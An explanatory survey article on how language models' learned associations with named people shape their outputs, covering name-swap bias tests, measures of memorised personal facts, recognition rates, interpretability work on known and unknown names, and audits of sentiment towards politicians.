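# How Language Models' Learned Associations with Named People Affect Their Decisions

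## What a model's belief about a named person is

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. Companies, researchers and public bodies use them to label documents, score applicants and write summaries. The training text contains a lot of information about individual people's jobs and reputations, some of it wrong. When a later task names one of these people, what the model learned about them can change the result, even if nothing in the task justifies the change.

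In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave models the sentence "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" and asked for the person's occupation. The instructions said to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose "entertainment". Sheryl Crow is a well-known American singer, but nothing in the sentence concerns her work. When Wang and Song replaced the famous names in their texts with invented ones and changed nothing else, GPT-5.6 Luna never supplied the famous person's occupation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" whichever name appeared, so a model can have learned who someone is and still answer only from the text.

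### How a model comes to know about people

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes an enormous amount of text, typically predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. The model picks up the fact that Sheryl Crow sings because texts that mention her tend to mention music too, without anyone entering the fact by hand.

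Developers then post-train the model. One common form of post-training is instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Another form rewards the model for outputs that people prefer. These steps turn a text predictor into a model that will answer a question or follow a rule such as "use only this document". But in the Crow case, GPT-5.6 Luna used its accurate knowledge despite a clear rule against doing so.

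Researchers use the term parametric memory for the information a model can produce from its weights alone. A system can also give the model documents at the time of the task. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), an early paper on this approach, joined a pretrained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia so that the system could look up passages before writing. Replacing the index updated the system's knowledge, and a person could inspect the passages it had used. Parametric memory cannot be updated or inspected in this way. Many current chat products search the web, but the pages they find do not remove what is already in the weights. A model that summarises a news article about a politician still has its earlier associations with that politician's name.

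Researchers call the jobs that people give a trained model downstream tasks. Three kinds matter for named people. In classification, the model picks a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative". In ranking and scoring, it puts people or documents in order or gives each a number. In generation, it writes free text, such as a short biography. An association with a name can change the label, shift a score by a few tenths of a point, or add a sentence about the person that may be false.

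### The word "belief"

An association is a link that a model has learned between a person's name and a fact, a trait or a tone. "Belief" is shorthand for such a link, and here it means a stable tendency in what the model outputs when the name appears. The word does not imply that the model has convictions or awareness.

This is close to a philosophical position called dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Some versions include dispositions to have conscious experiences. The thin sense of "belief" resembles the narrower versions, which leave experience out, but it covers only outputs.

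In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a similar idea but left the philosophical question open. They assumed that all of a model's answers about an uncertain matter depend on one hidden number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. They put each case to the model in 16 ways, such as asking it to state a probability, choose an action, or accept or refuse a bet. Their equations require the chance of a given decision to either only rise or only fall as the hidden number increases. If a model behaves as though it holds a belief, estimating the number from some of its answers should make it possible to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

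The study's cases concerned kidney disease, a party game with hidden roles and the outcomes of social science experiments, so it is not evidence that models hold coherent beliefs about named people. But it does supply a sensible standard, by which one unflattering sentence about a politician is weak evidence of a belief. Finding the same slant in a trait rating and a sentiment label, under differently worded prompts, would be much better evidence. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief can shift while a model reasons through a case, so it may be a property of a particular run as much as of the model.

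### The person, the namesake and the group

A name can affect a model's output because the model has learned associations with a particular person, because those associations carry over to someone else with the same name, or because the name suggests a gender, an ethnicity or a social class.

To have knowledge of a person, a model must recognise them, meaning it can state a specific, true fact about them from parametric memory. In Wang and Song's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in remembered occupations only for people it recognised.

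A namesake is a different person with the same or nearly the same name. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found that even a shared first name could affect earlier models, whose associations with famous politicians influenced text about anyone called Donald or Hillary. Wang and Song saw no such effect on factual labels from a first name or surname alone, and a name one letter away from the famous one had an effect in only about 1% of cases. A full match is different, because the text may not show which person it describes. Their sentence about the vegetable garden could be about the singer Sheryl Crow or a namesake. Nothing in it supports the label "entertainment", which is true if the gardener is the singer but false if she is an accountant with the same name. The model cannot tell these cases apart from the text, so effects on known people and their namesakes need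 studying together.

A name can also signal gender, ethnicity and class. When an experimenter replaces "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington" on a résumé, the model responds to a pattern across many people with similar names, even if nobody has ever written about a particular Jamal Washington. There is a large literature on these demographic effects, much of it about hiring. In studies of beliefs about individuals, they are mainly a confound that experiments have to control for.

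*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which signal membership of the elite. When the models had to divide 100 probability points among schools or universities of differing status, seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. But when the models assessed matched applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, the surname made almost no difference in most of them. The correlation between the strength of a model's association and the size of its effect on decisions was 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the figure is imprecise with only eight models. Even so, this demographic finding carries over to named people, as a reason not to infer too much from what a model outputs when asked directly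 about someone. A model that describes a person harshly may or may not mark that person down in a task, and only testing the task will show whether it does.

### The name-swap test

The usual test changes only the name in a text and records whether the output changes. For famous people, the method goes back to *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), which examined a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. On a scale from −1 to +1, the sentiment classifier scored the same sentences −0.30 and −0.60. The Rihanna sentence was rated less toxic but more negative, so the two classifiers had evidently learned different associations with the same singers.

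In their main experiment, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 real comments from each of four online collections and replaced a "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures in turn. If f(x) is the score of the original comment and f(xₙ) its score with name n inserted, the sensitivity to that name is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all the comments. They also measured the gap between each comment's highest and lowest scores across the names. The gap averaged a little over 0.10 for toxicity and between 0.36 and 0.42 for sentiment, which is about a fifth of the sentiment scale. Depending on the cut-off, roughly 10 to 40% of the comments with a toxic label could change label because of a name. These figures describe software from 2019, but audits of current models still use the method.

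Testing for bias by swapping names has two weaknesses that later researchers have tried to repair. The first is noise, because a model's answer can also change for trivial reasons. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) states the principle behind the test as f(x) = f(O(x)), where f is the model's decision and O changes only an irrelevant feature of the text, such as the name. The flip rate is the share of cases that violate this equation. When the researchers changed only the punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym in 300 pairs of texts, about 5% of decisions flipped. Swapping demographic markers such as names flipped fewer, 2.2% on average across 11 models. This suggests that the 5% baseline is rough, but an experimenter without a baseline would have reported all the flips from demographic swaps as bias.

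The other weakness is that two names usually differ in more than fame. Replacing Rihanna with Justin Timberlake changes the gender and the likely ethnicity along with the person, and the 2019 study had no matched names to separate these. Wang and Song gave each of 995 public figures up to four control names:

- one with the same first name and a new surname of similar origin;
- one with the same surname and a new first name;
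- one that differed from the real name by a single edit;
- one wholly invented, for the same region and gender.

They screened out controls that belonged to notable people. An unknown "Sheryl" signals the same gender as Sheryl Crow, so if the model treats the two differently in identical texts, the most likely cause is what it has learned about the singer. The controls are not perfectly blank, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14 to 20% of the wholly invented names when asked about them on their own.

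Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took a similar approach with 1,319 politicians. They gave each politician a fictional counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country of origin, and asked models how positive or negative a sentence was towards the person in it. Most of the differences between political camps disappeared with the fictional names. Models still labelled sentences slightly more positively with women's names, and less positively with Russian and other non-Western names. A politician and the fictional counterpart share these demographic effects, so comparing the two largely cancels them out.

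### When the name ought to matter

A name-swap test assumes that the right answer does not depend on the name, so every such experiment involves some judgement about which sentences meet that assumption. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should receive very different sentiment scores, because the meaning of those sentences depends on the name. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore filtered their sentences by hand. They rejected one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the International Monetary Fund, since the title would be false of almost anyone else. They accepted one about a recommendation that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties", because they considered the relationship general enough for other names to fit. A reader could reasonably disagree, since the sentiment towards the person in Mussolini's place may well depend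 on who it is.

Whether a model should use what it knows about a person depends on the task. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which one part asks short factual questions, such as the home town of the musician Kevin Abstract, that the model has to answer from parametric memory. Another part supplies a document with an instruction like "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources". There, a correct fact from memory counts as a fault if the document does not support it. Models that do well on one part do not always do well on the other. Among models available in late 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on the memory questions and 36% on the document tasks, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% and 62%.

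When a model is supposed to answer only from a given text, its knowledge of a person can cause two different errors. If the text settles the answer but the output still changes with the name, the error is entity bias. For example, a toxicity classifier's score for "I hate Rihanna" should not depend on whose name is in the sentence. If the model takes a label, such as Sheryl Crow's occupation, from what it learned in training instead of from the text, the error is a memory shortcut. Wang and Song describe such a label as "factually correct but methodologically invalid", so checking it against an encyclopedia would not reveal the error. Many everyday requests do not make clear whether the model should use only the text. Someone who pastes in biographies of possible conference speakers and asks a model to rank them may or may not want their wider reputations to count, and the model has to guess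 unless the user specifies.

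## How a model learns about a person and recalls them by name

How much a model retains about a person depends largely on how often the pretraining text repeats the same facts beside their name. A model retains little about someone who appears only twice on a club website. Researchers can estimate how much a model retains by asking it an open question about the person, or by comparing the probability it gives to a true statement about them with the probability it gives to false ones. The two methods produce rather different estimates.

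### Which people models recognise

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, used open questions to build a score called NameRank. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other named things. They gave each name with a short description, such as the person's job and field, and told the models to answer "unknown" if they did not recognise it. Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged each answer using a reference text. An answer counted as recognition only if it gave a specific, true fact that went beyond the description. Refusals, vague praise and facts about a namesake scored zero.

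NameRank is the share of the models that pass. If rec(m) is 1 when model m recognises the person and 0 when it does not, then

NameRank = [rec(1) + rec(2) + … + rec(36)] / 36

so a score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models recognised the person. Li and Shi put invented people through the same procedure, and these scored 0.02 or less, which suggests that lucky guesses add very little. When they used a model from a different company as the judge, the scores changed but the order of the groups did not. The table gives the average for some of the groups.

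| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Winners of the Turing Award, Fields Medal or Nobel Prize in Physics | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| People who originated a named method | 0.65 |
| Authors of papers that won a best-paper award | 0.53 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
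| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Listed authors of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

Li and Shi propose that models learn people's names through the named things those people make, because other people write about those things. Winning an olympiad medal takes rare ability, but it does not produce a tool or a paper that thousands of web pages will mention. Johnny Ho won three gold medals at the informatics olympiad and co-founded the AI search company Perplexity. He scored 0.28, while his co-founder Aravind Srinivas scored 0.75 and the company scored 0.89. The creation scored higher than its creator in 7 of the 10 creator-creation pairs that the researchers could compare.

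This account is plausible, but Li and Shi studied finished models and had no access to the training text. When they added the creation's name to the question about its creator, models did not recognise the creator more often, but this shows only that a prompt cannot supply knowledge that the weights lack. They came closest to studying training with 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, using Wikipedia page views as a dated record of public attention. Models recognised an event more often if attention to it had peaked higher, and the height of the peak mattered much more than how long the interest lasted. Li and Shi think this is because a big story produces many documents at once. However, page views count readers, so they are only indirect evidence of the amount of text.

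Academic standing only weakly predicts whether a model recognizes a researcher. Among 603 researchers, citation counts and the h-index, a common measure of productivity and citations, each explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition. Li's earlier study of 345 computer scientists put the figure for citations at about a third. Recognition also varied by country and institution. Computer science faculty in the United States averaged 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India, and staff at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than staff at two other Californian campuses with similar citation counts. Asking the questions in Chinese changed no group's score by more than 0.04, so the language of the prompt does not explain the differences.

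Most private individuals have not written or made anything that people discuss by name online, so a model reading an ordinary applicant's CV will probably have no specific facts about that person. But when given a list of academics or founders, a model will recognise some of them and not others, for reasons that have little to do with merit.

### Testing for a single stored fact

A low NameRank does not prove that a model has learned nothing about a person. The model may answer "unknown" out of caution, or mention only facts already in the description. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tests for stored facts without relying on which facts a model mentions. It represents personal data as a triple (h, p, v), where h is a human, p is a property and v is its value, for example (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). Its dataset, WikiMem, has sentence templates for 243 properties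 from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. The properties range from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions.

The method starts from a quantity called negative log-likelihood, or NLL. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The NLL of a sentence is

NLL = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

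so a lower NLL means that the model finds the sentence more probable. The raw figure can mislead. "Teacher" is a more common occupation than "botanist" whoever the sentence describes, and a name can hint at a gender or a nationality even if the model has never come across the person. Staufer therefore calibrates it:

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

Here h₀ is a generic subject such as "This person", and each h̃ is a garbled version of the real name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The part before α measures how much better the sentence fits the real name than the generic subject. The part after α measures the same thing for the garbled names, which only look similar to the real one. The weight α, which Staufer set to 1, controls how much of the second part to subtract.

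Suppose that Mara Velling, an invented person, is a botanist, and that a model produces these NLLs for the sentence "Mara Velling's profession is …" and its variants:

| Occupation | "This person" | "Mara Velling" | Garbled names (average) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| botanist (true) | 20 | 21 | 26 | (20 − 21) − (20 − 26) = 5 |
| teacher | 15 | 20 | 21 | (15 − 20) − (15 − 21) = 1 |
| singer | 17 | 22 | 22 | (17 − 22) − (17 − 22) = 0 |

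On raw NLL, "teacher" would beat "botanist" for Velling, with 20 against 21. After calibration, "botanist" ranks first because it fits the real name far better than it fits the garbled ones, so the fact counts as memorised. With α at 1, the "This person" column cancels out, and the score is the NLL for the garbled names minus the NLL for the real name (26 − 21 = 5 for "botanist").

Staufer also calculates how strongly a model has memorised a fact. Each candidate's margin is its score minus the best score among the others: 4 for "botanist", −4 for "teacher" and −5 for "singer". The strength is the true value's margin minus the average margin, divided by the standard deviation of the margins. For Velling, the average margin is −1.67, so the strength is (4 + 1.67) / 4.03, or about 1.4. The real experiments compared the true value with 100 alternatives.

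Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people, half with a high web presence and half with a low one. The facts were each person's occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, and each was worded 11 ways. All the models did better on the well-known people. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a memorisation rate of 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group.

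Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Pythia family, the rate for lesser-known people rose from 4% at 410 million weights to 12% at 6.9 billion, then fell to just under 10% at 12 billion. The rate was also lower in the 70-billion version of Llama than in the 8-billion version. But the average strength kept increasing, from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 in the largest Llama. Within this range, larger models seem to hold a similar share of the facts as smaller ones, but more firmly. All of these models are small by current standards, so the pattern may not continue in larger ones.

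The rates also depend on how strict the test is. For the figures above, a model had to rank the true value first consistently across the different wordings. If one successful wording is enough, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rises above 80% for every property. The looser test may be more relevant to downstream tasks, because a stored fact can affect a label if just one prompt brings it out. Even on the strict test, Llama 3.1 8B held at least one fact about 97 of the 100 lesser-known people. All of these people have a Wikidata entry, however, and a model would probably learn less about someone without one.

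### Unequal memory of scholars

Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, tested whether models can also recall a scholar's coauthors. They chose 1,596 scholars from ten disciplines and eight world regions, half from the most cited quarter and half from the least cited. They asked three models to list each scholar's coauthors without searching the web, and calculated the share of the real coauthors that appeared in the answer.

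DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for the highly cited scholars and 0.35 for the little-cited ones when measured against the research catalogue OpenAlex. Its scores were much lower against Google Scholar profiles, at 0.21 and 0.09, but the ratio was similar. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 4 Scout also did significantly better on the highly cited group.

The scoring was lenient. The researchers compared only surnames and accepted a match if the spelling was 60% similar. They also removed answers that were empty or had no support in the reference data, which are the most complete failures of recall. When they required 90% similarity, DeepSeek R1's scores on OpenAlex fell to 0.33 and 0.10. The absolute level of recall is therefore uncertain, but the stricter rule increased the highly cited scholars' advantage from a factor of two to more than three.

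Kalhor and Mashhadi think bibliographies are the main cause, since every paper that cites a famous article repeats its authors' names together. This can be consistent with Li and Shi's finding that citations explain little, because the coauthor study compared the two ends of the citation scale, where the average difference can be large even if citations poorly predict the result for any one person. The pattern had some exceptions, such as in clinical medicine, where DeepSeek R1 showed no significant gap against Google Scholar, although it did against OpenAlex.

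### People who share a name

Some of the first-name effects that Shwartz and colleagues found in models from 2018 and 2019 were very large. Given only the word "Donald", GPT-2 XL, the largest version of an OpenAI model from 2019, assigned a 71% probability to "Trump" as the next word. The probability was 99% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald", which is reasonable for American news. It was still 34% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", although nothing in that sentence suggests a president.

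The training text made a large difference. GPT-2 learned from web pages, and when given only a first name, its largest version supplied the expected surname for about half of a set of people who were often in the news. OpenAI's earlier GPT, which learned mainly from fiction, did so for none of them.

The researchers then had the models write 50 continuations of "Donald is a", and did the same for other common first names. They removed the names and trained a simple classifier to tell the texts for two names apart. For GPT-2 XL, the classifier's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every answer is right, was 0.92 for texts about Donald and 0.97 for those about Bernie, compared with 0.55 for all names. The Donald texts were also more negative, with a negative sentiment score of 0.55 compared with an average of 0.33. Fame cannot fully explain this negativity, because GPT-2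 XL's most negative texts were about Alice, at 0.62.

To test whether this could affect a task, Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 question-and-answer templates with slots for two names. They swapped the names and counted how often the answer changed when it should not have. RoBERTa-large, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, changed its answer in 9.8% of swaps and in 34.6% of those involving the name Hillary. A version fine-tuned on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that use many names generically, changed its answer in 2.5% of swaps. With extra training on reading comprehension, this fell to 0.2%. So there was already evidence in 2020 that the right kind of further training could remove most of the effect.

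Wang and Song's null result for shared first names and surnames is encouraging for current models. But their task, picking an occupation from a list, is much narrower than writing freely about someone called Donald, so the result does not show whether the old slant persists in free text.

Current models still have trouble with people who share a full name. Li's earlier study found that having a common East Asian surname roughly halves a researcher's chance of being recognized. This may be because the training text about any one Wei Zhang is mixed with text about many others, so the model doesn't firmly associate the name with one set of facts. It may then produce nothing, or fluently describe the wrong Wei Zhang. Li and Shi's judge needed a reference text for each person partly to catch this error, and ordinary users don't have one.

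### From the name to the answer

Before a model can use anything it has learned about a person, it has to assemble the name from tokens, the units into which a program called a tokenizer cuts text. The tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenizers of 12 models. About 23,000 names were a single token for at least one model, but only 4,052 were for all 12. Common and short names were the most likely to be single tokens, but frequency and length did not account for all the differences. At the same frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black voters as for names associated with white voters.

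Nayeem and Rafiei also compared 200 pairs of similar names, one whole and one split, inside three models. In the middle layers, the models gave slightly more weight to favourable adjectives such as "excellent" for the whole names when assessing a fellowship applicant. By the final layer this difference had shrunk, and in a hiring task it had reversed. The researchers could not match the names on how often they appeared in the training text, so the splitting itself may not be the cause. Their study covers first names in general and does not show whether splitting makes a known individual harder to recall.

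Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced what happens next in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They found much the same process that earlier researchers had described in other models. The text passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a representation, which is a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's representation to another's. Feed-forward components work on each token separately. For a prompt such as "Sheryl Crow's occupation is", the steps are roughly these:

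1. In the early layers, attention heads gather the pieces of the name into the representation of its last token, here "Crow". The model reads from left to right, so this is the first point at which the full name is available.
2. Feed-forward components in the early and middle layers add attributes that the weights associate with the name, such as music. The evidence for this step comes mainly from the earlier studies.
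3. In later layers, other attention heads pick out the attribute that the prompt asks for and carry it to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this by asking the model one question about a familiar song and another about an unfamiliar song. They copied parts of the model's internal state from the first run into the second and measured how far each copy moved the output towards the familiar song's answer. The representations at the end of the song's name mattered first, and the attention heads that carry information to the end of the prompt mattered later.

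When a name comes before the question, the model's representation of the name cannot depend on the question. The model may already have added "music" to its representation of "Crow" before it reaches the instruction to label a sentence about gardening. This could be one reason associations affect tasks that do not call for them, but it does not explain why only some models then use the association.

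### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for something inside the model that would indicate whether it had any facts to retrieve. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of representations, each a is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. For any token, nearly all the a's are zero. A direction that is active for one recognisable kind of input is often called a feature.

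The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they calculated the share of known items on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown items on which it was active. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known items, and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. The clearest "unknown" feature was active for an invented player, Wilson Brown, and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

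A feature that coincides with unfamiliar names need not have any influence on what the model does. To find out, the researchers changed the feature's strength directly, a technique known as steering:

x(new) = x + α × d

They did this in the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions about unknown items. The unmodified model refused some of the questions and made up answers to the rest. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused nearly all 100. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent that feature, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The researchers also strengthened random features for comparison.

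They traced this partly to the attention heads that fetch attributes, which normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was famous, so less information reached the answer.

These experiments are good evidence that recognition is a distinct step with its own effect on the answer, but they have limits. The added push was about twice the size of the representation, which is far from normal operation. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the study covered only basketball players.

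Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model that is now fairly old. The researchers traced how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. They found that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of features that lead it to say it lacks information is active for any question. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and topics become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. Nothing suppresses the default for Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise, so it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model stated that Batkin plays chess.

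The two accounts are fairly consistent. In both, the model has a signal for familiarity that is separate from the facts about the person, and changing that signal changes whether the model answers. But Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. In one test, activating the features for unknown names was unexpectedly not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

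### How false familiarity leads to an invented biography

A model's familiarity with a name is separate from the facts it has learned about the person, so it can have one without the other. A name may have appeared in the training text often enough to activate the "known" features, even though the model never firmly associated it with the fact a user wants. Those features then mistakenly suppress the default refusal, and the model produces the most plausible answer it can.

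Anthropic's researchers found a natural example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not name a paper. The "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model also declined to answer about Karpathy.

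A biography gives this error many chances to occur, because it normally covers birthplace, education, jobs and achievements, and the model may have solid facts about only one or two of these. If the name seems familiar, the model can fill in the rest with details that usually accompany the facts it has. For example, it can give a machine learning researcher a likely university and employer. These errors are hard to spot because they are typical of such people and appear alongside true facts. The same process could attach a famous person's real history to a namesake, since the familiarity signal responds to the name. Neither team tested whole biographies, so this paragraph extrapolates from their findings on single questions.

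Whether a model invents an answer depends on the type of question as well as on how familiar the name is. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four instruction-tuned models questions about invented people and things, such as which instrument a person played, and found large differences between types of question. For some relations, a model can get from its representation of almost any subject to an answer by one fixed linear calculation, which it can also run on an unfamiliar name. Across 15 relations, the closer a relation was to this linear form, the more often the models made up an answer and the less often they refused (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). The researchers consider this suggestive evidence for the mechanism, not direct proof. If they are right, an invented biography will tend to contain more of some kinds of detail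 than others.

Asking a model whether it knows a person is a poor way to find out whether it has the facts about them right. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" an item, it leaned towards "yes" even for items it had got every fact wrong about. Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better, then compared the answers with what each model had said about those names. A model's ranking followed how widely known a name was across all 36 models, with a correlation of about 0.6, but had almost no relation to that model's own record on the names it did recognise. The models were more reliable when one of the names was invented, almost never ranking it above a name they knew.

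## Evaluative classification: how a name shifts the label

Some labels record a judgement about a person, such as whether a news sentence is favourable to a politician or how serious an ethical lapse is. Language models can assign such labels in bulk, for example to track media coverage or moderate political discussion. The text often supports more than one label, so the model's associations with the person can affect which one it chooses. The person may be the target, whom the text describes, or the speaker, who supposedly wrote it. In both cases, most experiments use politicians.

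### Sentiment towards politicians

In a 2025 study of sentiment towards politicians, Elbouanani and colleagues took 450 sentences from European news, 150 each labelled positive, neutral and negative, and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each one. They did this in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and collected nearly 25 million predictions from seven models. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

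The researchers measured how much the labels varied with the name using entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is. If p(negative), p(neutral) and p(positive) are the shares of names for which sentence i gets each label, its entropy is

H(i) = −[p(negative) log₂ p(negative) + p(neutral) log₂ p(neutral) + p(positive) log₂ p(positive)]

and the model's inconsistency is the average over all m sentences:

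IC = [H(1) + H(2) + … + H(m)] / m

Suppose a model labels a sentence "negative" with eight of ten names and "neutral" with the other two. The entropy of the ten labels is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits. It would be 0 if all ten names produced the same label, and about 1.58 if "positive", "negative" and "neutral" were equally common. Entropy does not show whether the labels lean positive or negative, so eight "positive" labels and two "neutral" ones would also give 0.72. A model that called every sentence negative would score 0, so accuracy has to be checked as well.

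All 42 combinations of model and language showed some inconsistency. On average, models labelled sentences more positively when the named politician was left-wing, centre-left or centrist, and more negatively when the politician was right-wing or far-right. The slant was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages.

Some individuals had much more extreme scores than any political group. The Italian anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone had one of the highest average scores, at +0.14, and John F. Kennedy scored +0.13. Donald Trump scored −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Adolf Hitler −0.81. The fictional control names all scored between about −0.06 and +0.04, so a name's sound or apparent origin cannot explain the extreme scores.

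The models also often misclassified sentences with the original names in place, and four of them had F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.73 in English. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from sentences that were hard for the models to interpret. In the 2019 toxicity test by Prabhakaran and colleagues, names changed the score more when the original comment had a low toxicity score (a correlation of −0.48). This also suggests that a name can make more difference when the wording gives a weak signal.

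### A score that shows direction

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used a measure that does show which names a model favours. They tested 984 politicians, as well as countries and companies, on 16 open-weight models in English, Russian and Chinese. With four versions of each prompt, this produced 1.9 billion data points, about 784 million of them for politicians. The models performed four tasks on the politicians:

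| Task | Labels, from most to least favourable |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Leadership | excellent, good, bad, catastrophic |
| Policy intent | public good, populism, lobbying |
| Misconduct | minor lapse, conflict of interest, requires investigation |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentence templates for each task, with instructions to make the label clear from the context and to avoid details that fit only some people. In one template, financial disclosures reveal that X had undisclosed ties with firms affected by a policy, so the right label is "conflict of interest" regardless of who X is.

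The researchers calculated each politician's score in four steps:

1. They gave each label a weight. For misconduct, "minor lapse" counts as 3, "conflict of interest" as 2 and "requires investigation" as 1.
2. They multiplied each weight by the probability that the model gave the label, and added up the results. If the probabilities for one politician are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the raw score s is (3 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.2) = 1.9.
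3. They compared this with the scores of all the politicians on the same template, using δ = (s − μ) / σ, where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. If μ is 2.0 and σ is 0.1, then δ is −1.
4. They averaged δ over all the templates to get a score for the task, then averaged the task scores to get an overall score.

A positive score means that the name gets more favourable labels than the average politician's name does in the same sentences. The normalised score is useful for finding out which politicians a model favours, but because it is purely relative, it does not show how many labels would change. If names barely affected a template, so that μ was 2.000 and σ only 0.001, a raw score of 1.999 would still give a δ of −1. The score also cannot show whether a model treats all politicians harshly, because the average is always zero.

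### Differences between politicians and tasks

Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had the highest overall score, at +0.55, followed by the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny at +0.50. Trump had the lowest, at −0.87, followed by Silvio Berlusconi at −0.63.

Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians averaged +0.040, compared with −0.052 for right-wing and far-right ones. Elbouanani and colleagues measure such gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Here d was 0.961, above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. They calculated it from one average per politician, because with hundreds of millions of predictions even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

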